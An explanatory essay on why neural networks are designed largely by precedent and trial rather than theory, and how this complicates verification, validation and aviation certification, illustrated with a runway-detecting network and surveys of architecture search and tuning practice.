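# Neural network design without a theory: consequences for verification and validation

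## Design choices, verification and validation: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples, so networks can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as picking out a pedestrian in a photograph. This also makes them difficult to use in industries that have to show their machines are safe. Engineers can usually explain why each part of a conventional flight-control program is the way it is. The developers of a neural network can explain how they trained it and how well it did on their tests, but they seldom have a theory of why its design suited the problem.

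### What training settles and what the developer settles

The basic unit is the artificial neuron. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's depth is the number of layers, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. In an image network, according to Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, an early layer might detect edges, the next might combine edges into curves, and later ones might combine curves into shapes and textures, which the last layer uses to produce an answer.

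Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error with a formula (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic step as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. After many such steps the developer stops training and freezes the weights. Some networks go on adjusting their weights in service, but Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, judged the frozen kind easier to verify, because engineers can compute the expected outputs to within an acceptable error.

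One example is a frozen network that detects the runway during an aircraft's approach. For each image from a camera in the nose, it outputs the pixel positions of the runway's four corners, which the flight computer uses to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point. To build the detector, a developer collects thousands of approach images with the corners marked and uses them to train the network's weights, which may number in the tens of millions. Before training, the developer has to make a series of decisions.

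| Design choice | What it settles | Options for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input resolution | How much detail reaches the network | 512 or 1,024 pixels across |
| Layer type | How neurons connect | Convolutional layers, attention layers, a mix |
| Depth and width | How many layers, how many neurons in each | 18, 50 or 101 layers |
| Activation function | The curve inside each neuron | ReLU (negative totals become zero), tanh |
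| Form of output | What the network reports | Four corner points, an outline, a box |
| Loss | What counts as error during training | Squared pixel distance, or a formula that gives large misses less weight |
| Optimiser | The rule for changing the weights | Plain gradient descent, Adam |
| Learning rate and batch size | Step size, and images per step | 0.1 down to 0.00001; 8 to 512 images |
| Stopping rule | When training ends | A fixed number of passes, or when error on held-out images stops falling |

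Each row is a design choice, a decision that the developer makes rather than one that training learns from data. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections. Hyperparameters are numerical choices such as width, learning rate and batch size. Even three options in each of the nine rows would give 19,683 different detectors, and training one can take days.

Simon and colleagues point out that developers can inspect the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty to the complex ways these parts interact. The runway developer has no way to derive the entries in the table from the problem. A design theory would provide one, in the form of a body of results that predicts, from a description of a problem, which design will solve it, how well, and within what limits.

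### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the intended use. Mackall and colleagues use the old engineering shorthand of building the product right and building the right product. Suppose the runway detector is required to place every corner within five pixels of its true position, in daylight, with visibility above some minimum. Verifiers measure whether it does. Validation engineers must ask whether five pixels is accurate enough to land on, and whether the stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), match the airports where the aircraft will fly. Pullum holds in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in an online systems engineering guide, that these high-level definitions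 stay the same when part of the system is AI.

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets the applicable rules. In aviation, the effort that authorities expect depends on what a failure could do. Safety engineers first classify the failure, and the class gives a design assurance level from A to E, which sets how rigorous development must be. (EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, calls the level of a software or hardware item its IDAL.) For large aeroplanes, engineers usually pair the levels with these rates:

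| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual ceiling, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major: significant loss of margin, heavy crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or extra workload | 10⁻³ |
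| E | No safety effect | None |

The rates apply to failures of the aircraft and its systems. Developers do not normally calculate a failure rate for software, and at level A they could hardly measure one, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The level determines how much planning, review, tracing and testing the software must go through. The runway detector's level would depend on the system around it. If a wrong corner position could put the aircraft into the ground before anyone noticed, the detector would probably need level A. If it only advised a pilot who could see the runway, the level would be lower.

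Nobody measures the failure rate of conventional safety software directly, so confidence in it rests on linked documents and checks. For example, a landing-gear warning must sound a horn if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. A designer turns this requirement into an altitude comparison and a check on the gear signal, a programmer writes both as a few lines of code, and a tester runs the code at 499 and 501 feet with the gear locked and unlocked. Documented links connect the requirement to the code and the tests in both directions, which engineers call traceability. The tester also measures structural coverage, or how much of the program's internal structure the tests have exercised. If the tests never reach a line, either a test is missing or the line doesn't trace to any requirement.

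Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, reduce the scheme to a valid specification, an implementation that people can understand by tracing requirements to code, and extensive testing against a coverage criterion. Mackall and colleagues list the checks stage by stage. At the design stage, verifiers confirm that the design is traceable to the requirements, and also that the selected design "can be derived from requirements". For the gear warning, the derivation is almost trivial. The runway developer can trace "the network" to "find the corners", but no known chain of reasoning leads from "within five pixels" to "50 layers".

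### What a known reason for a design contributes

Safety engineers can defend software by analysis or by test results. *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, following a British defence standard, makes the same distinction and notes that arguments from testing are easier to produce. Knowing the reasons for a design helps with both kinds of argument, and we can distinguish four uses for that knowledge. No aviation standard lists the four in this form, though each corresponds to something that assurance engineers do.

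The most obvious use is to explain why the design should meet the requirement. The runway developer has a partial explanation of this sort. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern in nearly the same way wherever the pattern appears. Since the runway can appear anywhere in the frame, this is a decent reason to use convolutional layers. It doesn't help the developer choose between 18 layers and 50, or between one learning rate and another.

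A good reason for a design choice also has limits, and testers who know them know where to look for problems. Mackall and colleagues describe Newton's method, a training procedure that converges quickly near a minimum of the loss but may diverge elsewhere. A tester who knows this will check what happens when training starts far from a minimum. In the runway detector, a neuron late in a convolutional network may depend on only a limited patch of the image. If the developer knows the size of the patch, testers can expect difficulty in the last seconds before touchdown, when the runway appears larger than the patch, and can collect extra images from those seconds. For most rows of the table, nobody has such knowledge, so testers sample widely and hope to catch the weak spots.

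Developers also have to infer how a system will behave on untested inputs from its results on tested ones. If the gear warning works at 499 feet, they need not test it at 300, because the code contains a single comparison and both heights fall on the same side of it. This inference is harder for a trained network because many different functions fit the same training images. Which one training produces depends on the design's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The network that Mackall and colleagues considered avoided this problem because its task was small. It approximated 26 aerodynamic coefficients of an experimental F-15, each a known function of three to five variables. The engineers could test at values midway between the training points (for example, at 6.25 between 5 and 7.5) and check the slope for unexpected jumps. A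 colour image 1,024 pixels on each side contains about three million numbers, too many for developers to fill in the gaps between images in this way. To conclude that a detector that works on dry runways will also work on wet ones, the developer needs either wet-runway images or a reason to think that the design carries over.

When a design changes, someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. If the threshold in the gear warning moves from 500 to 600 feet, the links show which tests to repeat. If the aircraft gets a sharper camera, the runway developer may have to change the input resolution and train again, which will produce a completely new set of weights. Pullum lists "change anything, change everything" among the validation problems for machine learning. A developer who understood how resolution, depth and accuracy depend on one another could repeat only some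 of the tests. Without that understanding, the cautious course is to repeat them all.

### The claim and its history

The claim at issue has two parts. The first is that engineers have no established theory for matching a network's design to a problem and choose largely by precedent and trial. The second is that verification and validation suffer as a result, because nobody can supply the reasons just described. A sceptic could accept the first part and reject the second, on the grounds that certifiers assess the finished network, whose weights are open to inspection, testing and proof however the developer arrived at the design.

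Cheng and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a highway. They then calculated the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest when another vehicle was already on the left. The calculation reached a maximum for five networks, and the results did not rise or fall consistently with size. The three smallest of these gave about 0.69, 0.47 and 2.11 metres per second, in order of size, and the two largest gave somewhat less than 2.11. Only some of the networks could guarantee the safety property. Because the paper gives one result per size, the effect of size can't be separated from that of the random starting weights. Whichever caused the differences, a developer who had picked a size by habit would have had no warning of them.

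Complaints about the missing theory go back at least to NASA's early work on flight control. Mackall and colleagues included in their checklist an item to verify that the developers had designed an appropriate topology, their word for architecture, but they gave no criterion for what was appropriate. They wrote that there was "no simple answer to designing the correct topology". A developer could start with a small network and grow it, or with a large one and shrink it. They said that the topology for a given function could in principle be worked out mathematically, but that in practice people more often chose it by watching the learning curve. They did give a numerical rule for the amount of data, which was a hundred training examples per weight for an error of 1%. By that rule, a runway detector with ten million weights would need a billion images. Developers today use far fewer examples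 per weight. Simon and colleagues describe today's networks as overparameterised (very large relative to their data) and as generalising better than classical theory can explain.

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, made the broader point that neural networks did not fit the existing paradigms of software development and certification. By then, NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility had contracted the Institute for Scientific Research to write a guide. Taylor (2005), in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, brought together the first results at a time when, in the publisher's words, "no standards exist" for the task. The guide itself, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), distilled more than five years of research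 into a supplement to the IEEE's general standard for software verification and validation. In her later article, Pullum considers many of the techniques in these books still relevant, but says that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, has brought further challenges that remain unsolved.

Two publications from 2019 show how little had changed in network design. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, examined 43 papers and found no generally agreed set of engineering best practices for developing networks. They compared the field to software engineering several decades earlier. Boris Hanin, a mathematician who works on the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that design choices "are often made by trial and error in practice", which he thought a tough way to proceed when the options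 are infinite. The magazine described engineers running a thousand different networks to see which one did the job. It also mentioned rules of thumb, such as using convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for language. Transformers have since displaced recurrent networks in most language work.

The most recent statement comes from Simon and colleagues, who argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. Even they call present understanding "primitive" and concede that developers still train networks with methods that came mostly from trial and error, and that theory plays little part in developers' daily practice.

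## What theorems say about which network suits which problem

### A design theory, and a field that has one

Structural engineers have a design theory for beams. Suppose a steel beam of width b must carry a load F at the middle of a span L. If the steel yields at a stress σ and the engineer wants a safety factor s, the thickness has to be at least

h = √(3FLs / 2bσ)

For a load of 10,000 newtons (about a tonne), a span of four metres, a width of ten centimetres, steel that yields at 250 million pascals and a safety factor of two, the formula gives a depth of 69 millimetres, ignoring the beam's own weight. The engineer knows every input before anyone cuts the steel. The safety margin is explicit, and the formula is known to hold only for long, slender beams whose steel stays elastic. Quanta Magazine drew a similar contrast between neural networks and skyscrapers, whose designers expect them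 to carry a specified weight and survive a specified earthquake.

A design theory for neural networks would likewise start from measurements of the problem and attach a margin to the error it predicts. It would have to cover expressivity (whether any setting of the weights solves the problem well enough), trainability (whether training will find such a setting) and generalisation (whether the trained network stays accurate on new inputs). A runway detector can fail on any one of these alone. For example, training may never find suitable weights even though they exist, or it may find weights that work only on the training images.

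### What a network can represent

Mathematicians know most about expressivity. The perceptron, an early network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a single yes/no neuron and can only separate its inputs with a straight line. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, give the standard example of a function it cannot compute, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If we plot the four possible input pairs as the corners of a square, the two that give 1 are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the two that give 0. A network with two neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can compute the function exactly.

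In 1989 George Cybenko proved that one hidden layer is enough for any continuous function. Let f be a continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let σ be a continuous activation function that tends to 0 at one end and to 1 at the other. Then for any error ε above zero there are a number of neurons m and a set of weights such that

|f(x) − Σ aₖ σ(wₖ·x + bₖ)| ≤ ε for every input x,

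where the sum runs over the m neurons. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved much the same thing in the same year by a different method. Moshe Leshno and colleagues later showed that any continuous activation function will do unless it is a polynomial. Together these results make up the universal approximation theorem.

The theorem rules out almost none of the runway developer's options. Tanh and ReLU both qualify, as do networks with one hidden layer or fifty. Cybenko's proof also doesn't give a value for m, because he assumed that some function could not be approximated and derived a contradiction. Simpler proofs do give a count. With a single input, neurons that switch from 0 to 1 at chosen points add up to a staircase. If f never changes faster than one unit per unit of input, 100 steps keep the error within 0.01. With d inputs, a comparable construction divides the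 input space into cells of side δ and uses about (1/δ)^d neurons. If δ is 0.1, that means about a thousand neurons for three inputs and 10 to the power of three million for the three million numbers in a runway image.

Andrew Barron found a much better rate in 1993 for functions that satisfy a condition on their frequency content. As Mukherjee and Talukdar explain, the error then falls in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many neurons halve it. Developers could use this rate to choose a width if they could check the condition, but it applies to the function the network is supposed to learn, which the runway developer knows only from a few thousand labelled images.

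### Depth and width

Depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs. Two ReLU neurons can compute a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its input range and falls back to 0 over the second half. Feeding the output into a second copy of the tent produces two peaks, and a third copy produces four. Ten copies, with twenty neurons in all, produce a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds only one bend, so the same zigzag takes about a thousand neurons.

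Matus Telgarsky turned this observation into a theorem in 2016. In the version that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, for every large enough L there is a zigzag that a ReLU network computes exactly with a number of layers and neurons of the order of L². Every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons misses it by an average of at least 1/32. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a related result, also published in 2016, for functions that depend only on the distance from a central point. A network with two hidden layers can represent these functions at a moderate width, but a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. (Many authors count the output layer as well, and call this depth three against depth two.)

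Telgarsky, Eldan and Shamir all constructed their functions to show the advantage of depth. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, used a more ordinary function, multiplication. A network with one hidden layer can multiply n numbers with 2ⁿ neurons, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs on the inputs, and they proved that fewer neurons cannot achieve arbitrarily good accuracy. A deep network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, with at most 4n neurons. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) reports that multiplying 32 numbers takes 4,294,967,296 neurons with one hidden layer. It gives 160 for the deep network, although the 4n formula gives at most 128.

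To multiply 100 numbers, Quanta Magazine compared 2¹⁰⁰ neurons (about 10³⁰) in one hidden layer with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in two. But in Rolnick and Tegmark's construction, 1,024 neurons multiply only ten numbers. The first hidden layer splits the 100 inputs into ten groups of ten and uses 1,024 neurons for each group. The second uses another 1,024 to multiply the ten results, for a total of 11,264, which is still smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ by a factor of about 10²⁶. The two-layer figure is only an upper bound, though Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that the number of neurons needed doesn't grow much more slowly. They also trained networks to multiply 20 numbers, and the depths and widths that worked agreed fairly well with the prediction.

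Rolnick and Tegmark inferred from this, as a rule of thumb, that a network with n inputs needs at least log₁₀ n hidden layers to keep each layer no wider than about a thousand neurons. For the three million inputs of a runway image that would mean seven, but the rule is for multiplying inputs together, which a runway detector has no reason to do. Depth saves neurons only if the target function can be broken into small steps, as a long product can be broken into shorter ones. Most polynomials in many variables cannot be, and Rolnick and Tegmark note that these polynomials need exponentially many neurons at any depth. The theorems also do not cover ReLU, the most common activation function in the developer's table, although ReLU networks behaved similarly in the experiments.

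A network can also be too narrow for a problem, however many layers it has. Suppose an engine monitor has two inputs, temperature and pressure, and normal readings form a patch in the middle of the chart. The monitor has to draw a closed boundary around that patch. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved that a plain layered network can't do this if none of its hidden layers is wider than the number of inputs. Roughly, such a network can stretch and bend the chart but can't fold it, and its last step is to cut along a straight line. Because that line runs off the chart in both directions, the boundary does too. The monitor therefore needs at least three neurons in at least one hidden layer. The theorem applies to any network with two or more inputs and to a wide family of activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoids.

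Johnson's theorem comes closer than the others to the beam formula, because it gives a minimum size and testers can use it to predict what will go wrong below that size. However, it covers only networks in which each layer connects to its neighbours and no other layers. Many image networks are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output, and *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that the minimum does not apply to them. The developer also has to know that the boundary is closed, which is visible on a chart of temperature and pressure but not in a space of three million dimensions.

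### Whether training finds the weights

In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training can be intractable even for a tiny network. Their network had n yes/no inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, and each neuron could output only 0 or 1. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every example in a given list correctly. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem without the running time growing very rapidly as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

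Developers nonetheless routinely train networks with millions of weights. Blum and Rivest's result is about the worst case. They produced their hard lists of examples by translating another hard puzzle into training data, and photographs of runways don't arise in that way. They also fixed the network at three neurons, whereas a developer who can't fit the data can add more. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a 1988 result by Eric Baum that a hidden layer of about N/d neurons can separate N points with d inputs into any two classes, barring special alignments of the points. This is about one weight per example. A runway detector with tens of millions of weights and a few thousand training images has far more.

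A large network has many settings of its weights that fit the data, but this doesn't explain why small downhill steps from a random start should reach one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that networks optimise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. Rolnick and Tegmark point out that a modest network can compute some simple functions that take exponential resources to learn.

Some of the most useful design choices affect only how well a network trains. During training, the correction signal passes backwards through the layers, and each layer rescales it. If every layer halved it, less than a quadrillionth would be left after 50 layers, and the early layers would hardly learn. Residual networks give the signal a direct path around each block. Rolnick and Tegmark considered them no more expressive than conventional networks of the same size (the very narrow networks above are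 an exception), but far easier to optimise. Johnson cites a similar finding that many reported differences between recurrent network designs came from how well they trained. If that is typical, many practical differences between designs come from training, whereas most of the available theorems are about expressivity.

Poor trainability is probably the least dangerous of the three kinds of failure for verification, because the developer can see it. The error on the training images stays high, and there is no detector to certify. It does slow development, since the developer can't easily tell whether the cause is the depth, the learning rate or an unlucky choice of initial weights.

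### The no-free-lunch theorem

A low training error doesn't settle how the network will do on new inputs. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a limit that applies to every method of learning, which he restates in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning algorithm is any fixed rule that turns a training set into a predicted label for every input. Count mistakes only on inputs outside the training set, each mistake costing the same. If we average with equal weight over every possible way of labelling the inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half. In Wolpert's notation,

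E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where Φ is the expected loss outside the training set d, and A and B are any two algorithms.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with three yes/no inputs, which give eight possible cases, of which the learner has seen six. In a variant of their example, the six cases follow an obvious pattern, with the output always equal to the first input:

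000 → 0, 001 → 0, 010 → 0, 011 → 0, 100 → 1, 101 → 1

The unseen cases are 110 and 111. Four functions agree with everything the learner has seen, and the table gives the number of mistakes three learners would make under each.

| True outputs for 110 and 111 | Learner that follows the pattern (predicts 1, 1) | Learner that reverses it (predicts 0, 0) | Learner that predicts 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
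| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Predicting 0 for one unseen case and 1 for the other gives the same average. There are 64 ways to label the six seen cases, and the calculation gives the same result for each, so the average over all 256 functions of three inputs is one half.

Wolpert applies the theorem to choosing between learning methods. In cross-validation, a developer holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the held-back part. Wolpert imagines a second developer who keeps the candidate with the most errors. Both procedures are fixed rules for turning data into predictions, so the theorem implies that they do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible problems. Everyone would prefer the first developer's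 detector, but that preference rests on an assumption about how real problems relate to the candidates, and according to Wolpert no one has formalised it.

### Real problems are not drawn at random

Critics of the theorem object that it averages uniformly over all labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the argument that this amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn, because the next label is still fifty-fifty no matter how many examples the learner has seen.

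In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how far real data differ from the random data that no-free-lunch theorems assume. Their measure was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Random data almost never have short programs, since at most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the labels of real table and image datasets. On most of them, the labels shrank far below their raw size, which ruled out random labels with very high confidence.

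Goldblum and colleagues then looked for the same preference in the networks. They turned tables of data, such as records for predicting advert clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so the usual reason for choosing convolution didn't apply, but the networks still performed well. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as their complexity rose. Even GPT-2 models with random weights, before any training, favoured repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks share a general bias towards simplicity, which suits most real problems. The result with tables gives the runway developer reason to be a little cautious about the standard explanation for convolutional layers, though that explanation may still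 be right.

Goldblum and colleagues also defend choosing models by trial and error. Even if a developer picks from 100 million models by cross-validation on 20,000 held-back examples, a generalisation bound puts the gap between validation and test error below 3.4 percentage points, with over 99% probability. The calculation assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the held-back examples, and it can't show in advance that any candidate will be good enough.

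The textbook no-free-lunch theorem reaches its worst case when all inputs are equally likely. Real inputs are unevenly distributed, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a version of the theorem for such inputs. If the inputs are uneven enough, the original limit no longer applies.

Wolpert accepts that real problems aren't uniform, but doesn't think this helps much, because a developer still has to know in which way they aren't uniform and have an algorithm that matches. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that we then can't use the world's simplicity to explain that success. What counts as simple also depends on the language in which we measure it.

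*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a small example to show the difficulty of choosing a family of functions. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three points and gives 9 for 0. According to learning theory, choosing from a small family of functions helps avoid fitting the data by accident. But both functions belong to families of 361 members, so the theory doesn't determine which family the developer should use.

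Experience alone can't settle which network suits a problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch argument applies to learning from past problems just as it does to learning from past examples, so without some further assumption, a design's success on the last ten tasks guarantees nothing about the eleventh. Their solution is to favour predictors that have short programs given everything the learner already knows. This is optimal in a precise sense, but no computer can calculate it.

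Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less worried, and their position seems the most useful for assurance. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need uniform averaging, which is that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. But they argue that most standard methods also use a model, meaning a set of candidate functions supplied by the developer, and learning theory can justify the method relative to that model. Whether the model suits the task has to be judged from knowledge of the task, such as what is known about runways and cameras. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore rules out only a design theory that uses no information about the problem.

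### The missing description of the problem

The beam formula requires a load, a span, a width and a yield stress, all of which an engineer can find out in advance. Each theorem about networks also requires some fact about the problem, but for the runway detector these facts are either too coarse to guide the choice of design or unobtainable.

| Fact about the problem | What it would help to settle | Position of the runway developer |
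|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | Minimum width of a plain layered network | Known, but the same for every task with that camera |
| Frequency content of the target function | Width of a single hidden layer | Unknown without the function itself |
| Whether the target breaks into small steps | Depth | Plausible, with no accepted way to measure it |
| Whether boundaries in input space are closed | Minimum width | Not visible in so many dimensions |
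| Length of the shortest program for the labels | Whether a bias towards simplicity suits the task | Compression gives an upper limit, never the exact value |

Known symmetries are a partial exception. For example, a runway can appear anywhere in the frame. General compressibility helps explain why one kind of network can serve many tasks, but it doesn't distinguish a network of 18 layers from one of 50, because both may share the same bias towards simplicity. Data distributions, as Simon and colleagues put it, "have defied simple characterization". For now, the runway developer's description of the problem is a written requirement and several thousand images, and nobody has a formula for choosing a network from either.

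## How engineers choose a design, and how well the choices hold up

### From a published network to a finished detector

Developers have no formula for choosing a design, so they usually start from one that has worked for someone else. The runway developer might take ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, using weights that another team has trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network's last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet category. The developer replaces it with a layer that has eight outputs, for the horizontal and vertical positions of the four runway corners.

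The developer then divides the approach images into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing versions of the detector, and a test set for a final measurement. All the frames from one approach should go into the same set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if they were split between sets, a detector that had memorised its training frames would also do well on the frames in the other sets.

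The developer then tunes the network, usually starting from published hyperparameters. They might train it with learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, keep the rate that gives the lowest validation error, and then do the same for batch size, the loss and perhaps the number of layers. Each run also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. The version with the lowest validation error becomes the detector. If an assessor later asks why it has 50 layers, the developer may only be able to say that 50 layers gave an error of 3.9 pixels and 18 layers gave 4.4.

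A computer can do the tuning by grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values, or by random search, which draws each value at random from a range. Suppose the developer has time for 25 runs to set the learning rate and the batch size, and only the learning rate matters much. A five-by-five grid tries five learning rates five times each, while random search tries 25 different ones. According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search often matches or beats more structured methods given the same number of runs because performance typically depends on only a few of the hyperparameters.

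*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) reports how researchers with papers at these two leading conferences said they ran their experiments. The response rate was about 36% at one conference and 49% at the other. According to the survey's online summary, researchers tuned hyperparameters in the vast majority of experimental papers. They did so by hand in almost half of these, and most of the automatic tuning was grid search. They typically set three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models in the process. Fifty models would be about 0.25% of the runway developer's 19,683 possible detectors.

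Later reviews of two narrower fields found similar results. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviewed 99 studies that used deep learning to predict the performance of configurable software, and found manual tuning in 63 of them. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 41 of the articles it examined (73%) discussed tuning their own model, but only 14 gave the ranges searched and four gave the best values found. For the baselines, the older models used for comparison, 94% gave no ranges and none gave the best values. These surveys all cover researchers, and developers of safety-critical systems may well keep better records.

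### Architecture search against random choice

Researchers have also written programs to choose the architecture. In neural architecture search, a person defines a search space of permitted architectures and an algorithm looks for a good one. Most methods search only for a cell, a small block of layers, and stack copies of it to build the network in an arrangement that a person chose.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared architecture search algorithms with a simple random search. The random search trained randomly chosen candidates briefly, dropped the weak ones and trained the rest for longer. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, it reached an error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. The two also performed almost equally on a standard test of predicting words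 in news text. Another leading method, DARTS, still did better than this random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 conference papers introducing new search methods. None was exactly reproducible, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or the tuning records.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker baseline, the average architecture in each method's search space. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each pairing, they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random, all with the same training procedure. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random architectures had the higher average accuracy. They then measured how much other changes affected accuracy on CIFAR-10.

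| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best search method in place of random choice | 0.69 percentage points higher |
| Fullest training procedure in place of the simplest | More than 3 points higher |
| Best of 214 random architectures in place of the worst | 1.38 points higher (97.56% against 96.18%) |
| Deliberately inferior layer types in the cells | 0.18 points lower |
| New random seed, same architecture | 0.13 points either way on average, 0.39 at most |

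The best of eight random architectures came within 0.25 points of the best published result when trained with the fullest procedure, which included longer training, wider layers and several tricks, such as blanking out random patches of the training images. Yang and colleagues also trained 32 architectures twice, with different seeds. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs of architectures switched order.

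These results partly reflect how much work experts had already put into the search space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing a search method with both the average random architecture and the best of many random ones, to separate the method's contribution from that of the space. Some spaces leave more room for a method to improve on random search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tried random search on NASBench-101, a public catalogue of small architectures with their measured accuracies. Even after training 2,000 models, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test images, while the best architecture in the catalogue reached 94.18%.

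### Improvements to the transformer

Design changes that people devise have also done poorly when others test them. Most of the evidence is about the transformer, the architecture of most language models. Its attention layers let each word draw on information from other words.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented many published modifications to the transformer in one codebase, using a baseline model with 223 million weights. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and held either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant, then tested each version on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most modifications gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes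 that needed more weights or made the model slower. Several other helpful ones had been developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used.

To check for mistakes in their reimplementation, Narang and colleagues wrote to the developers of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new version was correct. Some modifications may also have needed different hyperparameters. The team tested this for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline, so they tried 25 other configurations. Only two of these improved on 2.40, and none matched the baseline.

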